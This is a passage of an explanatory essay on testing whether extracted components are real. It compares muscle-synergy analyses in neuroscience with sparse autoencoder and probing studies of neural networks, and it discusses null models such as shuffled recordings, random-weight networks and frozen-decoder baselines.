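Motor neuroscientists ran this kind of test much earlier, in 2006, when Matthew Tresch, Vincent Cheung and Andrea d'Avella built non-negative data from known synergies, added noise and compared how well different algorithms recovered them. PCA was generally the worst. NMF was reliable across most of the data sets, and independent component analysis after PCA, which *SAR* later adopted, was among the best. Finding the right number of synergies was harder than finding their shapes. On real recordings the better algorithms produced very similar synergies, which Tresch and colleagues took as evidence that the synergies were not artifacts of any one algorithm.

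That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the simulated data all contained synergies. The test measured how well the algorithms find synergies that exist, but it couldn't measure how often they find synergies in the output of a controller that has none. Agreement between algorithms also doesn't rule out the task or the limb as the source of the synergies they find, because every algorithm receives the same recordings.

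### Controllers without synergies

In *Synergy quality assessment of muscle modules for determining learning performance*, Fukunishi, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2024) trained a network to control 22 muscles of a simulated arm held in a fixed posture. The network received a target torque, or turning force, for the shoulder and the elbow, and set the activation of every muscle. Each of its 1,000 intermediate units had its own random pattern of connections to the muscles, so nothing in the network sorted the muscles into a few groups. The 12 targets were spaced evenly around a circle. Over 25,000 trials, training reduced the torque error while a penalty on the weights kept effort low.

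The researchers then ran NMF on the muscle activity from the last 100 trials. Three synergies explained 90 per cent of the variance and four explained 95 per cent. Someone with only the muscle recordings could have concluded that the controller used four synergies.

The network's design suggests why its muscle signals have so few dimensions. Its only inputs are the two target torques and two constants, and its output is a linear function of those inputs until the last step, which sets negative activations to zero. Once training has settled, the 22 muscle signals can therefore span at most three dimensions before that step: two for the torques and one for the constants. Any controller of this form would produce muscle activity with few dimensions on this two-dimensional task.

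Agents trained by reinforcement learning give similar results. In *Motor Synergy Development in High-Performing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Jiazheng Chai and Mitsuhiro Hayashibe analysed the joint movements of simulated robots that had learned to run as far as possible in a given time. Synergies emerged even though the agents received no information about them. In a Tohoku University statement on the study, *synergy emergence in deep reinforcement motor learning*, Hayashibe called this quantitative confirmation that "motor synergy can emerge even in deep learning as humans do".

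The result can also count against the biological hypothesis. *SynIL* (2026) reports that synergy in Chai and Hayashibe's agents increased during training, and points out that agents begin with random actions and settle into regular ones. Regular movement is easier to summarise with a few components, whatever its cause. If ordinary learning can create synergies in an agent, finding them in an animal is weaker evidence for a special mechanism. However, Chai and Hayashibe's components are patterns of joint movement, so they also reflect the mechanics of the running body. Fukunishi and colleagues' controller is a closer match to the EMG studies.

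### Synergies that help an agent learn

Some researchers take synergies from one controller and give them to another, which often learns faster as a result. *SAR*, which calls synergies a core mechanism of human motor organisation, tests this on simulated legs with 80 muscles. A policy that controlled the muscles individually trained for 1.5 million steps and did not learn to walk. The researchers extracted 20 components that captured over 80 per cent of the variance in its muscle activity, then trained a new policy that set only the strengths of these components. After another 1.5 million steps of training, the new policy walked 11.7 metres on average, compared with 0.8 metres for a policy that controlled the muscles individually for all 3 million steps.

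These components were clearly useful, but they came from a policy that had no built-in synergies and could not walk, so the analysis can't have uncovered a walking mechanism. The same procedure roughly doubled performance on a simulated robot hand that has no muscles and takes joint positions as commands. The comparison policies set every muscle or joint separately, so the gains may have come from these particular patterns, from having fewer numbers to choose, or from both. Giving another policy 20 random patterns would help distinguish these explanations.

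Fukunishi and colleagues also measured the drawbacks. They gave new networks four synergies, taken either from the individual-muscle controller or from similar controllers trained with the elbow straighter, and tested all the new networks in the original posture. Learning speed is the rate at which the error decays over trials.

| Controller | Final error (newton metres) | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
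| Individual muscles | 0.047 | 0.0037 |
| Synergies from the same posture | 0.065 | 0.0055 |
| Synergies from a partly extended elbow | 0.060 | 0.0049 |
| Synergies from a fully extended elbow | 0.089 | 0.0015 |

Synergies from the same posture made learning about 50 per cent faster but left the final error 40 per cent larger. Those from the fully extended elbow slowed learning by 60 per cent and nearly doubled the error. All of these synergies came from controllers without synergies, so their origin can't explain the difference. Their geometry explains it better. In further simulations, Fukunishi and colleagues made sets of four "synergies" from randomly chosen muscle patterns. How evenly the resulting torques spread around the circle of targets predicted most of the variation in learning speed ($R^2 = 0.85$).

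Estimates of the performance loss vary. Fukunishi and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation of arm reaching by Mazen Al Borno, Jennifer Hicks and Scott Delp, who found only a slight loss with a realistic arm and reported that performance depended on the algorithm that extracted the synergies. Others, including de Rugy and colleagues in the wrist study, found significant losses.

Synergies had another kind of benefit in walking simulations. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to set muscles individually and another to use ten synergies per leg. The individual-muscle controller learned sooner and earned more reward, but the synergy controller walked more like a person. Its muscle activity stayed within the range of human variation for all eight muscles compared, while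 the other controller's fell outside that range for five.

Restricting the controller made it more human, but this is not clear evidence that people use synergies, because the synergies came from a man's recorded walking and so carried information about human gait that the individual controller never received. Park and colleagues derived them from estimates of his muscle activity rather than from EMG. The optimiser that produced those estimates minimised the total effort consistent with his movements and had no synergies built into it.

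Faster learning adds to the reasons Tresch and Jarc gave for the appeal of muscle synergies, but the agents can't show that an animal's spinal cord contains synergies.

### When every part is visible

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games and analysed its transistors as if they were neurons. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped one game but not the others. Those transistors take part in simple operations such as addition and have no special connection to any game. Jonas and Kording also ran non-negative matrix factorization on the transistors' activity. Some of the resulting components matched real signals in the chip, such as its clock, but they did little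 to explain how the chip computes. So a component can correspond to something real without being a step in the computation that interests the researcher.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations instead of stopping at the first good one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

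Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect ones. They then listed every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found 536 per circuit on average. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

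As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

Some of these explanations are compatible with each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, from overdetermination, where a network contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. In the second case, the circuits are all real, and it is a mistake to call any one of them "the" mechanism. More targeted interventions can help show what each pathway contributes. But when two readings of the same neurons are incompatible, the only way to choose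 between them may be to restrict which kinds of explanation count.

### From toy systems to large models

A method that fails on an artificial problem may still work on a real one, because the artificial problem can be harder in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but their problem may have more interference between features than a real model does. With 20 random directions active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions, their combined overlap with an absent feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, almost half the strength of a feature that is present. The layers of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so if 100 features were active there, the same calculation would give about 0.21. Less interference could make real features easier to find, even if correlations between them have the opposite effect.

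Success on simplified data carries over to real activations even less reliably. TopK recovered the simplified data's features almost perfectly, but on real activations, versions of it with parts frozen at random values performed almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artifact of the simplified data.

The best evidence that synthetic tests are relevant is that they reproduce patterns seen in language models. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, as on real activations, Matryoshka SAEs do well on feature quality but reconstruct poorly, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on feature quality, and supervised readouts beat both. The benchmark is therefore a plausible place to study why SAEs fail, but its recovery rates aren't estimates for a real model, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they are correlated, and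 some may not be linear.

Méloux and colleagues also looked for circuits in a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its small final layers, where they found 3,209. It is not known whether the problem grows or shrinks in a language model. Explanations became more numerous as the toy networks grew, and a language model is vastly larger. But it also has to do far more with its neurons, which reduced the number of explanations in the toy networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

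## Null models: what the same analysis finds where nothing was learned

When the true components are unknown, researchers can run their analysis on a null model, which is a system or dataset that lacks the structure they claim to have found. If the analysis finds equally good components in the null model, the original components are not evidence for that structure. The comparison is fair only if researchers repeat the whole procedure on the null model, including the choice of the best components, because each step can improve the score by itself.

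Beating a null model rules out only the explanations that the null contains, so it matters what the null keeps from the original and what it removes.

### Shuffled muscle recordings

The usual null model for muscle synergies is the same recording with each muscle's readings shuffled separately over time. Researchers then run NMF again on the shuffled data. *Speed-Dependent Modulation of Muscle Activity Based on Muscle Synergies during Treadmill Walking* explains that shuffling keeps each muscle's values, range and variance but removes the relationships between muscles. In that study, the real recordings had a higher VAF than the shuffled ones in every case.

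A null model also shows how high VAF can be without any coordination between muscles. In *Motor modules account for active perception of force*, ten people resisted an external force while electrodes recorded eight arm muscles. With about five synergies per person, the median VAF was 97 per cent for the real recordings and 64 per cent for data without structure. Part of that 64 per cent arises because VAF measures variation from zero rather than from the mean. A flat line at a muscle's mean therefore scores 50 per cent if the standard deviation equals the mean. Fitting eight muscles with five components raises the score further, so a cut-off of 90 per cent is closer to chance than it may appear.

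Even so, beating shuffled data is a weak result. *Dynamic cerebral autoregulation is preserved during orthostasis and intrathoracic pressure regulation*, a cardiovascular study that shuffles its signals in the same way, states the null hypothesis that every reading is an independent draw from one distribution. Nobody in the synergy debate believes this about muscles. Walking requires some muscles to work together and others to alternate, however the nervous system is organised. Fukunishi and colleagues' simulated arm controller had no built-in synergies, but its 22 muscle signals could span only about three dimensions, so NMF would easily fit its recordings better than shuffled copies of them. *Speed-Dependent Modulation of Muscle Activity Based on Muscle Synergies during Treadmill Walking* treats the higher VAF of real data as a sign of neurophysiological organisation and not an artifact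 of NMF. The comparison supports the claim that NMF alone did not create the fit, but not the claim about the nervous system.

Shuffling also makes the null too easy to beat in another way. Muscle activity rises and falls gradually, so two unrelated muscles can be correlated by chance in a short recording. This rarely happens with shuffled readings, which jump from moment to moment. *The amplitude-amplitude cross-frequency coupling method*, which measures coupling between muscles rather than synergies, uses a stricter null. It treats each signal as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of every wave and randomises the phases (the points at which the waves start). The new signals fluctuate at the same rates as the originals but no longer line up with each other.

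Researchers can also scramble the synergies rather than the recording. *Consistent visuomotor adaptations and generalizations can be achieved through different rotations* extracted each person's synergies before a motor adaptation task and used them to reconstruct the muscle activity recorded during and after it. The researchers then shuffled the muscle weights within each synergy, 100 times per person and block, and compared the fits of the original and shuffled synergies. Shuffling keeps the same weights but assigns them to different muscles. If the original synergies fit better, the muscle groups from the first recording still describe the later ones. This is a more specific finding than beating shuffled EMG, although the groups could still come from the limb.

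Researchers still use the ordinary shuffle. *Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization* (Philipp, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside the VAF of four synergies in two monkeys. The paper's main evidence about the nervous system comes from surgery on the monkeys' tendons.

### Surrogates that keep simple correlations

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham's 2017 paper, *Structure in neural population recordings*, addresses a similar problem in recordings of many neurons. Such recordings form a three-way table of neurons, times and experimental conditions, with simple correlations along all three. A neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, neurons often respond alike, and similar conditions produce similar responses. A striking pattern in the whole population could be a by-product of these correlations. Shuffling the data can't test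 for this, because it destroys the correlations along with the pattern.

Elsayed and Cunningham generated surrogate data that keep the averages and the correlations across neurons, times and conditions but are otherwise random, then ran the original analysis on them. They tested, among other claims, that activity in the motor cortex rotates during reaching, meaning that its main components trace roughly circular paths. The rotation was stronger in the real recordings than in the surrogates, so simple correlations did not explain it.

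This kind of null can't test every claim. PCA depends only on averages and covariances, so surrogates that keep the correlations between muscles would give almost the same principal components and explained variance as the original recording. Comparing the two therefore couldn't show whether the nervous system had synergies. The surrogates could still test a further claim, such as that the strengths of the synergies follow a particular course over time.

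### Networks with random weights

In a network, researchers can remove the learning itself. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of language models for which the untrained starting versions are also public. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions:

- the trained model;
- a version with random numbers in place of all weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
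- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents each token at its input;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model label them and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen active example above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random network predicts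 text too badly to have any good performance to recover.

The noise control suggests that latents in random networks respond to individual words. A random network still gives the word "Paris" the same vector every time, so a latent can detect that vector and a judge can correctly describe it as responding to "Paris". In the noise control, the vector is different at each occurrence, so a latent has nothing stable to detect.

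Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent topics or tones that many words can express. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. Entropy therefore distinguished trained models from randomised ones, which the label scores did not do.

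High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, however. The noise control had high entropy throughout, but its latents responded to many tokens and nobody could describe them. Randomised networks had describable latents with low entropy. Only the later layers of trained networks combined good label scores with high entropy, so the two measures are more useful together than either alone. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

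### What a random network passes on

One reply to these results is that the SAEs may have described the random networks correctly. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The strengths are the same as before, and only the directions have changed. If an SAE recovers $z$, the structure is real, but it was already in the input, so crediting it to training would be a mistake.

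Random layers may also make activity look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small, random two-layer network, and did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. Both became easier for an SAE to reconstruct with sparse latents. The researchers leave open whether language models with random weights mainly preserve the sparsity of their input or add to it.

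Other comparisons have clearly favored trained networks over random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because rare words often line up with rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare. Another likely reason is that a single move does not show where all the pieces are. The network has to work that out from the whole game, which random layers are unlikely to do. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of a one-layer language model by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores did separate trained from random.

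Comparing a trained agent with a random-weight network should therefore be a more demanding test for some features than for others. If the agent's camera image contains a red door, the analysis can easily find a "red door" feature in a random network. A feature for the agent's planned route is less likely to appear there, unless the room's layout leaves only one route.

### SAEs with frozen parts

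Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, in which the directions of the latents stay at random values while the encoder learns when to activate them;
- a frozen encoder, in which each latent responds to a fixed random direction and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

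In the main comparisons, frozen baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. If these standard scores reflected learned features, the trained SAEs should have won by a wide margin.

The interpretability score is again a judge model's accuracy, this time on 100 passages, half of which activate the latent. Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activity differs most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. For causal editing, the researchers copy selected latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving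 the others unchanged.

The three comparisons do not all involve the same baseline. These are the average results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
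| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing with one latent but was far behind on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on causal editing but did worse on probing. Across three layers from two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim that the baselines matched trained SAEs in general is therefore too strong, but they still did far better than they should have if a good score required learned directions.

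The frozen decoder in the table has some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, much as Elsayed and Cunningham kept simple correlations in their surrogates. Explained variance was only 0.430 with completely random directions. Matching the covariance raised it by 0.14, and the trained SAE was another 0.28 higher.

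### Above chance and above the null

The same score can look impressive or unimpressive depending on the comparison. For probing with one latent, guessing should give 0.50. The results include a check on this, because one frozen SAE in another model, Llama-3-8B, failed completely. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500. For the trained SAE in the table,

$$\text{score above chance} = 0.721 - 0.500 = 0.221,$$
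$$\text{score above the null} = 0.721 - 0.692 = 0.029.$$

The frozen decoder reached 87 per cent of the trained SAE's gain over chance. The remaining gap of 0.029 is about as large as the trained SAE's standard deviation between runs (0.026). There is good evidence that a single latent can predict these properties, but little that it does so because the SAE learned the right direction.

The chance level for causal editing should be about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails every test of changing a fact and passes every test of leaving other facts alone. The failed SAE's score of 0.485 agrees with this. In the table, the trained SAE scores about 0.22 above chance and the frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it. The frozen decoder therefore achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain, even though its raw score of 0.554 is about three quarters of the trained SAE's.

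In Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs and the baselines all scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of these edits was much better than doing nothing, so the similar scores are not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones. Only the middle layer of Gemma gives a useful comparison for causal editing.

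### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder did best on causal editing, but it may have learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature lies within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close matches with the feature but leaves room for partial ones. If $d$ is a latent's starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

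$$0.8\,d + 0.6\,f.$$

This direction has length 1, satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore contain a strong learned signal along with its random part.

A tighter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum similarity with a perpendicular feature to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these small drops that the scores depend little on learned directions. But 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical similarity between random directions, so the latents could also have learned a useful part of their features.

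Their better evidence comes from ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. An SAE can evidently reach most of its final explained variance before its directions change much.

Another problem is that both decoder baselines let the encoder learn freely. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines, and not on the decoder's directions. Results with a frozen decoder therefore can't show that these scores are possible without learning, and the frozen encoder is the better null. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so training the encoder does make latents easier to describe.

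On probing, however, the frozen encoder reached about 62 per cent of the trained SAE's gain over chance. Probing picks the best latent from tens of thousands, and some of these will match almost any property by accident. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing, and the results support that narrower claim.

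### A test against randomised copies

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with all its weights randomised.

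The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the principal components of each layer with whether the sentence was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, but a correction for multiple tests would remove them. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is less likely to be luck, because random layers can preserve information about the words in a sentence, and those words carry information about its sentiment.

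The paper's remedy is a formal test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 copies score at least as high as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of copies, but with 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

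*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probes, using 100 randomised copies of the model for each. For sentiment in BERT, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the copies. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The randomised copies of this model kept its trained embeddings, which alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the later layers of the trained model were clearly better than random ones.

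The sentiment result shows that this probe could not separate what BERT computes from what the words already contain, not that BERT contains no information about sentiment. The choice of randomisation matters for the same reason, because copies with trained embeddings test what the later layers add, while fully random copies test what training adds as a whole. Passing the test shows that training improved the score, but not that the researcher's explanation of the score is correct. Methods that intervene on networks also need null models, since some of them find explanations even in random networks.

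### Random labels for probes

An older control, introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), keeps the network but changes the probe's task. They gave each word a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

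Suppose a large probe is right 97 per cent of the time on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, while a small one reaches 95 and 70. The large probe is more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the small one. The large probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because the probe could have memorised most of the answers. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, had low selectivity. However, a control task such as random labels cannot show whether training produced the information, because a selective probe could still succeed on a network with random weights.

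### Choosing among thousands of latents

When researchers search thousands of latents for those related to a property, they need to know how many of the matches are due to chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activity that has the same correlations with the other latents. Researchers generate it without looking at the labels, so it adds no information about them. To count as real, a latent has to predict the labels better than its own copy does.

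Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of the smallest Pythia model, kept the 512 most active latents and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. One classifier then received all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs and learned to predict whether each sentence was positive. If $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight for latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight for the copy, the score is

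$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For a latent with no information of its own, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many accidental finds lie at or above $t$. The method chooses the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

This selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 latents can have scored $-0.158$ or less, because 12 would have pushed the ratio just over 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than 10 per cent of the selected latents should be false discoveries on average. One assumption is doubtful here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution, but an SAE's latents are never negative and are usually zero for most inputs.

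Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not misses. If two latents both respond to "terrible", the classifier can do without either one if it has the other, so the method may select neither.

A selected latent is "real" only in the sense that it predicts the label beyond what the other latents predict. In a network with random weights, a latent that detects "terrible" could also be selected, since the word itself predicts a bad review. To claim that training produced the latent, researchers would need to combine knockoffs with randomised copies of the network.

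### The alternative that each null rules out

| Null model | What it removes | Alternative that a clear win rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled EMG | Relations between muscles and smoothness over time | The algorithm would fit independent readings equally well |
| Phase-randomised signals | The alignment of signals with each other | Unrelated signals with the same rhythms happened to correlate |
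| Shuffled weights within a synergy | Which muscle has which weight | Any pattern with the same mix of weights would fit |
| Surrogates with matching correlations | Structure beyond averages and simple correlations | The pattern is a by-product of those correlations |
| Fully random network weights | Everything the network learned | The input and the architecture are enough |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the later layers learned | The embeddings already contained the information |
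| Fresh noise in place of each token | Any stable link between tokens and activations | The labelling method finds describable latents in anything |
| Frozen decoder | Learned directions | Random directions with a trained encoder are enough |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Large changes in direction | Directions near their random starting values are enough |
| Frozen encoder | Learned patterns of activity | A large enough set of random detectors is enough |
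| Control task | Any link between the labels and language | The probe memorised the labels |
| Knockoffs | A latent's own link with the label | The latent stood out by luck or through its correlation with other latents |

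## How limbs and tasks produce synergies without neural grouping

Shuffling recordings removes the effects of the limb and the task along with any grouping by the nervous system. A stricter null model would keep the limb and the task and remove only the grouping. In *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012) built two such models, one for a moving limb and one for a limb pressing against something fixed.

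When Kutch and Valero-Cuevas say that a synergy has a non-neural origin, they mean that it is descriptive, arising because the limb and the task left few other workable patterns to choose from. The nervous system still generates all the muscle activity.

### Muscles that resist being stretched

In many synergy experiments, researchers push a limb in various directions, or move the floor under it, and record how the muscles respond. Bending a joint changes the length of every muscle that crosses it. For a small movement, the change is the angle multiplied by the muscle's moment arm, which is the distance between its line of pull and the joint's axis. If $R$ contains the moment arms, with one row per muscle and one column per joint, then

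$$\delta s = R\,\delta\theta,$$

where $\delta\theta$ lists the changes in joint angle and $\delta s$ the changes in muscle length. In a leg with 44 muscles and three hinge joints, the length changes can therefore vary along at most three dimensions.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas then assumed that each muscle resists its own stretching and ignores all the others. A muscle that lengthens becomes active in proportion to the stretch, and a muscle that shortens stays silent:

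$$\mathrm{EMG}_i = g\,\max(0,\,\delta s_i).$$

Even a single hinge joint can produce synergies without neural grouping. Suppose two muscles in front of the joint have moment arms of 3 and 2 centimetres, and two behind it have moment arms of 4 and 1. Bending the joint backward stretches only the front muscles, so the activity is always a multiple of $(3,2,0,0)$. Bending it forward gives a multiple of $(0,0,4,1)$. NMF would find these two synergies and explain all of the variance, although no muscle's response depends on any other muscle. There are two synergies, even though the joint can move in only one way, because muscles that shorten do not produce negative activity.

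To apply this to real anatomy, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas tied the seven tendons of cadaver index fingers to motors that kept them taut. They moved the fingertip around its plane of motion, measured how far each tendon travelled, and converted these distances into simulated EMG. Two principal components explained over 80 per cent of the variance in every finger and posture they examined. In a computer model of a leg with 44 muscles, they moved the foot ten centimetres in each of 16 directions, and five components explained over 80 per cent of the variance.

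Researchers had also treated synergies that reappear in other postures as a sign of neural origin. The five components from one leg posture passed this test too, reproducing more than 80 per cent of each muscle's simulated activity in the new posture over large parts of the foot's range. *Generalizability of muscle synergies in isometric force generation versus point-to-point reaching* (2023) makes a similar argument, citing the small number of synergies in each of two arm tasks, and the overlap between the tasks, as support for a neural basis. However, both tasks use the same arm, so its mechanics could also contribute to the overlap.

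The stretch experiment used no living muscle, and real responses to stretch are more complicated than the formula. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas found similar results with an exponential or S-shaped response instead of a linear one. They wanted a counterexample, so the assumed response only has to be possible and need not describe how people actually react.

### Every way of producing a force

When a limb presses against a fixed surface, its muscles hardly change length, so stretching can't explain the synergies. For this case, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas worked out which muscle activations could produce the required force. They fixed a fingertip to a force sensor and pulled the finger's seven tendons in all 128 combinations of on and off. They used the readings to estimate the force each tendon produces at the fingertip.

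They then calculated the feasible activation set for a force of a given size in each of 16 directions, allowing no twisting and no force outside the plane. They pooled the corners of these flat-sided sets and ran PCA on them. For the finger, as few as two components explained over 80 per cent of the variance. The computation grows exponentially with the number of muscles, so they used a simpler model of the leg with 14 muscles. That model needed seven components.

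The low dimensionality in this analysis arises without a controller, partly because some muscles' forces cancel. A finger can tense opposing muscles together without changing the force at its tip, and it can use much the same combinations whichever way it presses. These combinations account for much of the total variation.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas compared the finger's ratio of components to muscles with ratios from published studies of people and cats. The table also includes their two leg models.

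| Source | Components | Muscles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadaver finger, force | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Leg model, force | 7 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Leg model, stretch | 5 | 44 | 0.11 |
| Human reaching, EMG | 5 | 19 | 0.26 |
| Cat balance, EMG | 4 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Human balance, EMG | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |

The finger's ratio is within the published range, but it is a poor guide to arms and legs. The leg's ratio for force is higher than any published ratio, and Kutch and Valero-Cuevas accept that feasible forces alone would not predict very low-dimensional EMG from a leg. Stretching is a more plausible explanation for the results of the balance studies, where experimenters move the floor. The ratio also depends on the cut-off and on the number and choice of muscles, as Steele and colleagues' arm simulation showed, so a match between two ratios is only weak evidence of a common cause.

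### What a valid test would require

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas set out their recommendations in a flowchart, which starts with whether the task mainly involves movement or force.

- If the limb moves, researchers need a model that predicts muscle activity from changes in muscle length. They can then check whether independent responses to stretching would produce the same synergies. In 2012, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas did not think anyone could build a good enough model, because detailed models of EMG covered only muscles that stay the same length.
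- If the limb presses in all directions but always with the same strength, researchers need a mechanical model of that limb. They calculate the feasible activations and check whether the recorded activity has fewer dimensions than the limits of the task would produce.
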